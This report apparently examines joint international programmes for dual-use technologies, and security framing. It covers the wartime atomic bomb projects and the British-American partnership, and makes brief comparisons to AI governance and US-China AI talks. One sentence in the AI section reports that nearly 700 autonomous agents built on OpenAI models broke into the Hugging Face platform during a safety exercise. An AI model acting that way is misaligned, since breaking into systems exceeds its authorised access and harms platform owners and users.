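# Joint international programmes for dual-use technologies and the effect of security framing

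## Background: dual-use technology, joint programmes and security framing

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or equipment serve both civil and military purposes. Nuclear energy is the standard historical case, and governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as another. Such technologies can be expensive, and they affect every country's safety, so governments have more than once considered developing them together. Britain and Canada worked with the United States on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1946 a group of American experts proposed that a single international body take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy worldwide. These efforts raise the questions of whether states that may fight each other can build a powerful technology together, and what happens to their cooperation once governments present the technology as a matter of national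 security.

### What makes a technology dual-use

Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* reports that the European Union's 2021 export regulation defines dual-use items broadly, to include any software, technology or other item that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need authorisation for anything on the regulation's control list. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the list includes nuclear materials and facilities, computers, lasers and telecommunications.

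In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) accept that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and compare twenty-four weapons technologies on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is high for battleships, which look nothing like cargo vessels, and low for many drones, whose military and civilian versions look the same. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing will also see much that is unrelated to the inspection.

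Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A modest rise makes fuel for power reactors and a much larger one makes material for a bomb, and the same kind of plant can do both. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are therefore hard to distinguish, but Vaynman and Volpe class the technology as narrow in use. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's other military forces, and they think this explains why states have been able to accept intensive nuclear inspections.

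A general-purpose AI model, which can perform many kinds of task from a user's instructions, is also dual-use. A model that helps a programmer find and repair faults in software can also help an attacker find faults to exploit. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release in 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. AI can also be dangerous without a malicious user. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that act over many steps without a person directing each one), built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material requires further processing, which takes time, whereas switching an AI model from civil to military use may require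 only a different request.

Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in what they call a "dead zone". Military and civilian uses of these technologies are hard to tell apart, and the technologies are ubiquitous, so states need intrusive inspection to catch cheating but cannot tolerate what the inspectors would learn. States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in that zone. General-purpose AI probably belongs there too, since so many industries and armed forces use it. Their evidence concerns agreements to limit weapons, however, so applying it to joint development requires some care. Partners in a joint project see each other's work by design, which makes cheating within the project easier to spot but also exposes more of what each partner does.

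### Two routes to an atomic bomb

The nuclear cases are hard to understand without some physics, which the philosopher Ord (2022) explains in detail in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Fission happens when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, splits a nucleus and releases part of its energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938. Splitting one nucleus releases very little energy, but it also releases more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in what physicists call a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, about eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. A reactor keeps the average at one new fission per fission so that it releases energy steadily, whereas in a bomb the reaction must grow uncontrolled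 before the heat blows the material apart.

Nuclear bomb designers in the 1940s could choose between uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 occurs in nature but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is unsuitable for a bomb. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns first into neptunium and then into plutonium-239.

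The uranium route to a bomb was difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using the tiny difference in weight between their atoms. Gaseous diffusion, the main American method, required enormous factories because each step improves the mixture only slightly and has to be repeated many times. Ord attributes about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb effort, to this separation work, but his own cost breakdown assigns that share to the whole Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. The three separation plants there account for 51% of the project's budget. Construction made up 89% of the cost of gaseous diffusion. The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and its spending that year came to about 0.4% of American GDP. Once the material existed, the bomb itself was fairly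 simple, with an explosive charge firing one piece of uranium down a barrel into another.

The hard part of the plutonium route was designing the bomb. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists could separate the two, although they had to do it on an industrial scale and, because of the radiation, by remote control. The plant at Hanford that produced the plutonium took 20% of the budget. But reactor plutonium contains an impurity that would start the chain reaction before a gun-type bomb could fully bring the material together. The designers instead had to use precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once, a technique called implosion. Ord thinks they would probably not have managed this in time without three particular experts. The Americans pursued the uranium and plutonium routes in parallel and finished the first bomb of each type within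 three days of each other.

All five great powers that worked on reactors began before they knew a reactor could make bomb material. They wanted a scientific test bed and perhaps a source of energy. A government could therefore have entered a civil partnership in good faith in 1939 and found itself in a military one a year or two later.

Ord also distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few gifted people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and labour. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost. Partners can share insight on paper but cannot take it back, whereas a factory stays on the territory of the state that built it. A partner that contributes mostly ideas may therefore have little left to bargain with after sharing them.

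The need for industry on this scale also came from the methods used at the time. After the war, small Soviet and American teams got centrifuges to work, and these separated uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the other approaches. So the expense that made a partner attractive in 1942 was not a permanent barrier to working alone.

### Four degrees of cooperation

Officials use the word "cooperation" for arrangements that ask very different things of a state. It helps to tell four of them apart:

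1. Exchanging information: governments tell each other about results, methods or accidents, and each carries on with its own work.
2. Limiting or inspecting national work: each state keeps its own programme but accepts a ban, a ceiling or foreign inspectors.
3. Running a joint programme: two or more states fund, staff or govern the development work together.
4. Handing development to a common body: an international organisation does the work, and its members give up the right to do it themselves.

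By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China had agreed to exchange information on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both governments' wording. They would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had spoken in May of working together on the "development and governance" of AI (TAG24), but the September wording contains no offer to build anything jointly. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two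 governments to discuss technological cooperation at all.

Exchanging information is the least demanding degree of cooperation, but it can still help another country arm itself. In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson tried to estimate how much, in its covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Explaining the report's plan at the United Nations would mean releasing some secret information. The committee thought this might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to arm itself with atomic weapons within five years. It doubted that any country other than Britain and Canada was in that position, and it expected little effect on slower programmes.

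Limits and inspection require more of a state, because it has to let outsiders judge its conduct. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes how its consultants began with this option and unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. They argued that civil and military atomic work had many steps in common, and that no police force could keep up as long as nations competed in that work. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Their conclusion now looks too sweeping, since states later accepted nuclear inspections, but their explanation of why inspection is hard has held up well.

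A joint programme, unlike a common body, does not by its nature prevent members from doing the same work on their own. Britain folded its atomic expertise into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner and then restarted a national bomb project after 1945, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international agency with exclusive jurisdiction over every intrinsically dangerous operation. Individual nations and their citizens would have lost the legal right to carry out such work, so a national project like Britain's would have been illegal. The report argued that this would remove the rivalry between nations, which would in turn make inspection manageable.

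In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. The term covered both inspection and common ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise seven influential proposals from 1944 to 1946. These ranged from a Soviet proposal to ban atomic weapons, with each country punishing violations under its own law, to the American consultants' proposal for an authority that would own the mines. Supporting international control therefore committed a politician to rather little unless they specified which version they meant.

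### Security interests and security framing

Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to a state's safety or survival, so that security officials and security rules take priority. It tends to lead to secret research, vetted staff and export bans, and to defence ministries deciding matters that science or trade ministries would otherwise decide. Scholars use "securitisation" for the process by which an audience comes to accept such exceptional measures.

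A security interest differs from a security framing, although the two usually occur together. In 1939 a German atomic bomb was a real danger, however people described it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the neutron chain reaction six years earlier, urged his colleagues to keep their results quiet. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and on 22 April its article in *Nature* showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later, Ord writes, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed at once. The timing does not prove that the article caused the meeting, but the threat that concerned Szilard was clearly real.

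The Danish physicist Niels Bohr understood the danger as well as Szilard did but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought secrecy itself was a grave threat. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations on international control, warning of an arms race if they did not. Bohr's argument was also about security, but it used shared-danger framing, presenting the bomb as a danger to all states together.

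An appeal to purely national security can also support dealing with a rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former officials that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because this argument for cooperation is framed in terms of US advantage, it may persuade sceptics in Washington but could make Beijing wary.

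To isolate the effect of framing, one would hold the facts about the threat fixed and ask whether describing them differently would have produced a different institution. History seldom allows this comparison, because governments raise the alarm most loudly when the threat really has grown. A partnership that collapses amid talk of national survival might also have collapsed without it, because one partner feared the other would gain more. Cases in which people with much the same facts chose different framings, as Szilard and Bohr did, are therefore better evidence than cases in which the alarm and the danger rose together.

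### Three tests for a joint effort

The nuclear record is the richest one available, but it is a narrow base for general claims. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt at international control amounts to a single observation. They also list ways in which AI differs: private companies lead its development, knowledge of it is widespread, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country has built. What the record can do is show where partnerships run into trouble, provided one asks the same things of each:

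- Did the partners join, in the sense of committing money, staff or authority rather than signing a statement of intent?
- Did the programme deliver the technology its founders wanted?
- Did the partnership last once the emergency, or the government that began it, had passed?

A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another. An alliance might build what it set out to build but break up within months, while a laboratory with a dozen member states might last for decades and produce little of military or commercial value. The atomic authority proposed in 1946 was never set up because the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to join it. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this failure overdetermined, given the two governments' mistrust and conflicting interests. Because the authority never operated, we do not know whether its scientists could have run the world's reactors and mines.

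## How the wartime nuclear programmes were organised

Five great powers worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War: Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Only the United States finished one before the war ended. All five programmes began as national ones, but they are relevant to joint programmes because anyone who proposes building such a technology jointly has to say who would do the jobs that the American managers did. In 1939 the five countries started from much the same published physics, but they differed in how soon their governments took the idea seriously, whom they put in charge, and how much industry they could spare.

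### Britain

Physicists in Britain were the first to work out that a bomb might be practicable in wartime. This depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin in Paris had published an estimate of 44 tons, which no aircraft could carry. Early the next year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working in Britain, considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which have not been slowed after fission. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put the critical size at about one pound. They could not reliably estimate the cost of separating the uranium but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". They sent their paper to the government instead of a journal.

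That spring the government set up a committee to check the idea. Its codename, MAUD, came from a misunderstanding, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. Niels Bohr had ended a telegram from occupied Denmark with greetings to "Maud Ray Kent", his children's former governess, and the recipients took the name for a coded reference to something atomic.

The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but became convinced that a bomb was possible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do the damage of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a gaseous diffusion plant costing about £5 million could produce a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. The chemical company ICI expected the material for the first bomb to be ready by the end of 1943. The committee also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended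 first, since no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon, so even in 1941 the case for the bomb did not rest wholly on Germany.

The MAUD cost estimate was far too low. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much. An accurate estimate might well have deterred the British government, but it went ahead and moved the work into a new directorate, codenamed Tube Alloys, under Wallace Akers of ICI. The cabinet minister Sir John Anderson was responsible for the directorate.

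Britain never built the plant during the war. The MAUD Committee was already struggling to find enough scientists, and it expected the plant to need the same highly skilled labour as turbine-making. In *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, Gosling (2010) writes that Britain did not have the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership under the 1943 Quebec Agreement.

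### The United States

American scientists approached their government early and got little support. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Navy representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who was trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia. The Navy asked only to be kept informed, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, which the US government published in August 1945. In October 1939 a friend of President Roosevelt brought him a letter from Albert Einstein, which Leo Szilard had helped to write, warning of extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the research in those two years, which university laboratories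 carried out.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, changed this. In June 1940 he needed less than ten minutes with Roosevelt to get approval for a National Defense Research Committee, which took over the Uranium Committee and had better access to money. A year later he became director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. But he still had no good reason to ask for a large uranium programme. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel had told him that a bomb was possible at an indeterminate date, certainly not before 1945. The panel was right about the date, but its finding was a weak case to present to a president who might soon be at war. In July Bush received a draft of the MAUD report, which gave a method, a quantity of material and a delivery date.

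Historians disagree about the next few months. Ord says Briggs filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and little happened until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over and took the news to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Ord counts Bush among the people who held the work back. Gosling says Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, acted at once, and that Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October. Both accounts could be partly true, because Briggs could have set one copy aside while Bush acted on another. Still, Ord's claim that a badly run committee held the programme up for three years looks too harsh. Conant announced what Smyth calls an "all out" effort on 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, which makes the delay closer to two years. By the spring of 1942 the programme had plenty of money but was short of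 time.

The American programme now needed factories, which scientists could not build. Vannevar Bush assigned the construction to the Army Corps of Engineers, and in August 1942 the army created the Manhattan Engineer District. Its first head put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. In September the army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had acquired the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials.

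Very few people stood above Groves. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) describes a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush, an admiral and two generals, one of whom was Groves. The committee was in charge of developing and making the bombs and planning their use. Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on 28 December 1942.

Private companies did most of the building and ran the plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont for the plutonium work, but its managers resisted and thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Bush recommended that the government cover contractors against any loss. He mentioned a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, and damage claims that might arrive years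 later. No company could have insured itself against these risks. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.

In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not tell which of four production methods would work, so they recommended all four. Groves's committee dropped the centrifuge that November but took the other three straight to full scale without the usual pilot plants, which caused a great deal of trouble. The electromagnetic plant used huge magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. The first line of magnets broke down within weeks of starting, and Groves shut it in December 1943. Meanwhile, the gaseous diffusion plant needed a barrier, a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square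 inch, and nobody could make one that was good enough.

By 1944 it seemed that no single method would produce enough enriched uranium in time, so Groves ran the plants in sequence, with slightly enriched material from one becoming the feed for the next. This meant redesigning equipment in one plant to suit the limitations of another. Groves could order that because he controlled all the plants, whereas the heads of rival projects would have had to negotiate it.

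Ord puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak the project employed nearly one in a thousand of the US population. Conditions were bad and turnover was high, so around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, excluding $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. Ord's total is consistent with this, since it includes the bombers but stops in August 1945. However, both rely on the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the underlying accounts are correct. Gosling gives a higher figure of about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, without itemising it. Even the lowest of these totals is more than four times the $400 million that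 Bush forecast in December 1942. His forecast of the timing was more accurate, as he saw "a good chance" that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945.

### Germany

Germany had a secret nuclear project months before Roosevelt set up a committee on the subject. When the war began, Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons branch, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin (Walker 2014, *Eine Waffenschmiede*). Kurt Diebner, an Army Ordnance official, was the main administrator. The chemist Paul Harteck oversaw efforts to enrich uranium and make heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, which slows neutrons in a reactor), while the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg worked on reactor theory (Walker, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*). Heisenberg started as an adviser to the Berlin institute and became its director in 1942.

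Several groups worked on Germany's nuclear programme, and they did not always help each other. *German nuclear program during World War II*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes an account in which competing groups under Army Ordnance, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute and even the Postal Department squabbled over materials and withheld information from one another. The account probably exaggerates how separate the first two were, since the army controlled the institute for much of the time.

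Despite its divisions, the German programme was still competitive in the spring of 1942. In April, German physicists got more neutrons out of an experimental reactor than they put in, three months before the Americans did. But the war in the east was going badly and Army Ordnance needed weapons it could use soon, so it gave up the project, which passed to the Reich Research Council, a science funding body.

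The best-known meeting took place that June, when Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats the meeting as decisive, with Heisenberg sceptical and Germany abandoning the idea of a bomb. The South African Military History Society tells a story in which Speer asked one of the scientists how much money he needed, was told "50 000 Reichsmark", and concluded that the work would produce nothing of military use soon. The story is not well attested, and it attributes the army's withdrawal to the meeting, although the army seems to have lost interest some months earlier. Speer probably confirmed a decision that had already been made.

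In 1942 Germany decided against an industrial crash programme, and research continued slowly on a small scale. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors, so they depended on heavy water from a single large plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also arranged their uranium in layers for most of the war. In February 1945 they tried a lattice, the layout Szilard had thought of in 1939, and came close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

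Whether the scientists wanted to succeed is still disputed. The writer Robert Jungk claimed after the war that Heisenberg and his circle had not wanted to build a bomb. According to the Deutsches Museum, this became more believable when eighteen scientists, including Heisenberg, publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany. Walker finds that they certainly knew their research led towards a bomb, though they grew more torn about it. On either account, ministers heard no confident promise of a weapon that could affect the war. Germany could have paid for one. Ord notes that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Its shortage of first-rate scientists was harder to fix and largely its own doing, since half of the German nuclear physicists cited before 1933 had emigrated.

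### Japan and the Soviet Union

Japan ran two projects. The army backed Yoshio Nishina's group at the Riken institute in Tokyo, and the navy backed Bunsaku Arakatsu's at Kyoto. Ord puts the Japanese effort at about 100 researchers soon after it won moderate government support in 1941. Gosling records that the Japanese built several cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles to high energies) but could not keep the bomb a high priority as shortages worsened. They lacked uranium, among other things. Dividing the work between the services cannot have helped, but a single project would have had the same uranium shortage. In Washington, Bush told his superiors that Japan was probably not a competitor on Germany's level, but admitted that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation".

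The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939 but gave it lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. It revived the work in 1943 with a laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. They had a couple of tonnes of uranium, but a graphite reactor needs about 50. They had also wrongly concluded that a reactor could not run on natural uranium, because they had only considered mixing it evenly with the graphite or heavy water. They learned of this mistake from material supplied by Soviet spies.

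For most of the war, the Soviet programme was no larger than a university department. It became something like the Manhattan Project only after the Americans had proved that a bomb would work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, with authority to direct industry and labour to building the bomb. Kurchatov estimated that uranium seized in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The first Soviet test followed in 1949.

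The staff figures in the table, which come from Ord, cover different groups. The American figure includes builders and plant operators, while the Japanese figure includes only researchers.

| Country | Who decided and who managed | People | Money | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Anderson as minister; MAUD Committee, then Akers at Tube Alloys | Scientists already scarce in 1941 | £5 million estimate for a plant it did not build | Moving from laboratory to factory |
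| United States | Roosevelt; Briggs, then Bush, then Groves | About 125,000 at the peak | $15 million in three years, then $1.8 billion in three | Low priority until late 1941; uranium separation in 1943–44 |
| Germany | Army Ordnance, then the Reich Research Council; Diebner and Heisenberg | Small groups at several institutes | Research funds, no industrial programme | Loss of army backing in 1942; no working reactor by 1945 |
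| Japan | Army and navy separately; Nishina and Arakatsu | About 100 researchers | Research funds, no industrial programme | Shortage of uranium and other materials |
| Soviet Union | Stalin; Kurchatov, with Beria over him from August 1945 | About 50 in 1943 | Small until August 1945 | Low priority and little uranium |

### Secrecy as a way of managing

Secrecy in the American programme began with publications. Szilard, who had failed to stop the Paris team from publishing in 1939, persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. He also got the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a letter on how to make plutonium. In 1940 Bush blocked further articles on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee that oversaw the research, although they had done much of the best work. The leaders used code words even in their own notes, calling plutonium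 "copper" and uranium-235 "magnesium", according to the Nuclear Museum.

Under Groves, secrecy grew into compartmentalisation, the practice of telling people only what they need for their own task. Many employees learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions without much regard for ordinary politics. As long as the White House supported him, he could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes without defending each one in public. Secrecy therefore concentrated authority as well as hiding information, and by speeding up the work, that concentration may have helped the programme as much as keeping secrets from Germany did.

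It is hard to say how much withholding papers achieved, because scientists evidently did not read everything their rivals published. If Fermi had published on graphite, German physicists might have noticed their mistake and stopped relying on Norwegian heavy water. But Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in the American journal *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. The Soviets overlooked an American article on neptunium, the step before plutonium, for three years.

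Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from Western journals, and inferred that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940, while the more familiar account dates it to 1942, when the young physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin about the silence. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided giving this away. A later slip, in the Smyth Report, was more avoidable. Groves had commissioned the report, which the US government published in August 1945, so that everyone would know which facts were public and which were still secret. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem in running reactors that Groves had meant to leave out. The second edition omitted the sentence, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned that the subject was important.

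Secrecy also kept useful work from the people who needed it. The physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium for the navy, which was interested in powering submarines. He used liquid thermal diffusion, a method in which the lighter atoms tend to collect near a hot wall. Roosevelt had told the army to keep the navy out of its deliberations on the bomb, and Groves did not know how far Abelson had got until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then had a plant with 2,142 of Abelson's columns built quickly at Oak Ridge to supply feed for the electromagnetic plant. The exclusion was not the only cause of the delay, since Bush and Conant had seen reports on the method in 1942 and thought it would take too long. But the separation between two armed services of one country helped keep Abelson's progress from Groves, the person best placed to use it, even though an admiral sat on the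 committee above him.

Secrecy also limited safety review and policy discussion. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the world. His colleagues did further calculations and satisfied themselves that it could not happen. They were right, but secrecy meant nobody outside the project could check. Ord compares this with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which exploded with three times the predicted force because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord also thinks the atomic scientists were doing much of the best thinking about how to handle the weapon, and criticises Bush for instructing them in 1941 not to discuss policy. Any outside government with people in the project would have faced the same rules.

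### Commitment, management and industry

Of the three explanations usually given for the American success, political commitment has the best evidence behind it, because the United States can be compared before and after the commitment was made. The country had much the same universities and companies from 1940 to 1943, yet spending rose more than a hundredfold once Roosevelt and the army backed the project. The comparison is imperfect because the MAUD report and the attack on Pearl Harbor also fell in this period, within five months of each other. The German programme strengthens the case somewhat, since its physicists were level with the Americans in the spring of 1942 and fell behind after their government chose not to back them on an industrial scale. Bush wrote that without the highest priorities the American project might not be worth continuing for use in the war.

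Industrial capacity clearly mattered for speed. Britain had the best theory and a willing government in 1941, and its lack of industrial capacity is the main reason it did not go on alone. Capacity seems to have mattered less for whether a country could build a bomb at all. The Soviet Union built one four years after a ruinous war, though it had captured uranium, stolen designs and the certainty, from the American programme, that a bomb could be built.

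The case for unified management is the weakest of the three. Germany and Japan had divided programmes and failed, but they were also short of other things they needed. The division may have been a symptom of weak government interest, since a government that badly wanted a bomb would presumably have made its rival groups work together. The American programme had rival groups too, with laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago each pressing its own method. But Groves and the small committee above him could move money and materials between methods and close one down. In November 1942 they ended the centrifuge as a route to the bomb and cut the work back to limited research. That power would be difficult to reproduce in a joint programme, where each partner is likely to favour its own method. The centrifuge's main developer was a professor at the University of Virginia, and a partner government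 would have been much harder to overrule.

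## The British, American and Canadian partnership, 1940 to 1958

The British and Canadian governments were partners in the Manhattan Project. From August 1943 their scientists worked with the Americans under an agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, and two years later the project produced a bomb. The partnership broke down within a year of the war's end. The United States would not share what Britain most wanted to know, Britain built its own bomb, and the two countries did not resume the full exchange of weapons information until 1958.

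### Britain lets an offer pass

In the autumn of 1940 Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led a mission to Washington with the physicist John Cockcroft. According to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*, the two sides found that their uranium programmes ran in parallel, though the American one was less urgent, and they set up a system for exchanging information. The Americans probably gained more from it at first. Ord points out that they went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons. The British told them that a bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would drive the uranium apart too early.

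Roosevelt wanted to go further than exchange. OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, records that he asked Vannevar Bush on 9 October 1941 to draft a letter to the British. Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943* quotes Bush's note of a conversation that month in which the two men agreed that it would be best to do the whole job jointly in Canada. The United States was still neutral and could cooperate with a country at war more easily on Canadian soil. The American who carried Roosevelt's letter to London offered to have his government pay for the research and development.

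The British were unenthusiastic. Margaret Gowing, the official British historian, believed that Churchill had answered the letter, but Villa compared the two leaders' files and found no direct reply. Gowing and Villa both write that the British held back mainly because officials did not want to share so powerful a weapon. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes a warning to Churchill from his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Cherwell wrote that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be at that neighbour's mercy.

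Cherwell was right about the danger, but the refusal also depended on the belief that Britain could manage alone, which the MAUD Committee's low cost estimate had encouraged. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, knew that Britain did not have the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot plant, and he told Churchill that British research was "a dwindling asset".

In June 1942 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in conversation to share information without restriction. They did not write the agreement down, which according to the International Churchill Society (2013) later allowed American managers to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be. Anderson finally proposed a joint effort on 5 August. In Villa's view, the Americans had concluded in April that their offer had come to nothing, and they now thought that the British programme was collapsing and that Britain was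 asking for a full share in the control of theirs.

### The Americans close the door

In December 1942 James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote to Bush that the United States should in effect drop the British (the letter is reproduced in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, 2012). Conant worried in particular about sharing science freely while restricting exchange on development, since nobody could say where one ended and the other began. Roosevelt's advisers decided that the United States would share information only in areas where Britain could help, and only if Britain could use it at once. Britain was not building plants, so this ruled out most of what it wanted.

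On 16 February 1943 Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments while refusing to give any about its own. The US State Department's *List of papers* shows that he wrote twice more on 27 February and again on 20 March. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's assistant, first asked for details of the misunderstanding and then promised an answer soon, but the British foreign secretary was still asking for one in mid-April.

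Both sides knew that Britain wanted the information to build a bomb after the war. It could no longer hope to build one during the war, and Villa describes a post-war bomb as an absolute priority for Churchill by 1943. The American rule gave Britain information that would help to defeat Germany and withheld information that would help it to become a nuclear power afterwards, so it was not simply unfair.

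Britain and Canada probably could not have forced the Americans to cooperate by withholding Canadian uranium. Older histories suggest that they could have, and that they carelessly let the Americans buy it up, but Villa's figures make this hard to believe. Before December 1943 the Belgian Congo had supplied 6,500 tons of high-grade ore and Colorado 2,000 tons of poorer ore, against 690 tons from Canada. Even if the Americans kept every route to the bomb going, they would need 4,404 tons by February 1945, and they expected to have 4,518 from the Congo and Colorado alone. Canadian heavy water offered little leverage either. The plant was in British Columbia, but the United States had paid for it and controlled the designs. British officials urged Canada to seize it anyway, but C. D. Howe, the Canadian minister of munitions, only explored the idea.

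Canada was more useful as a go-between. Chalmers Jack Mackenzie, who ran its atomic work, told Anderson in May 1943 that Canada would not support a team competing with the Americans. In July he politely reminded General Groves that a government could easily break contracts between the US Army and private Canadian mines. Howe then took control of all Canadian uranium on 28 July. Villa thinks these moves must have convinced the Americans that they had to compromise, but his own ore figures suggest that the Americans had little to fear.

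His other explanation is better. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, were among the men advising Bush on exchange. They cared most about an early invasion of France and thought Churchill was trying to avoid it. Churchill accepted a revised American timetable for the invasion and gave up part of Britain's commercial rights in atomic energy. In return, Britain and Canada became junior partners.

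### The Quebec Agreement

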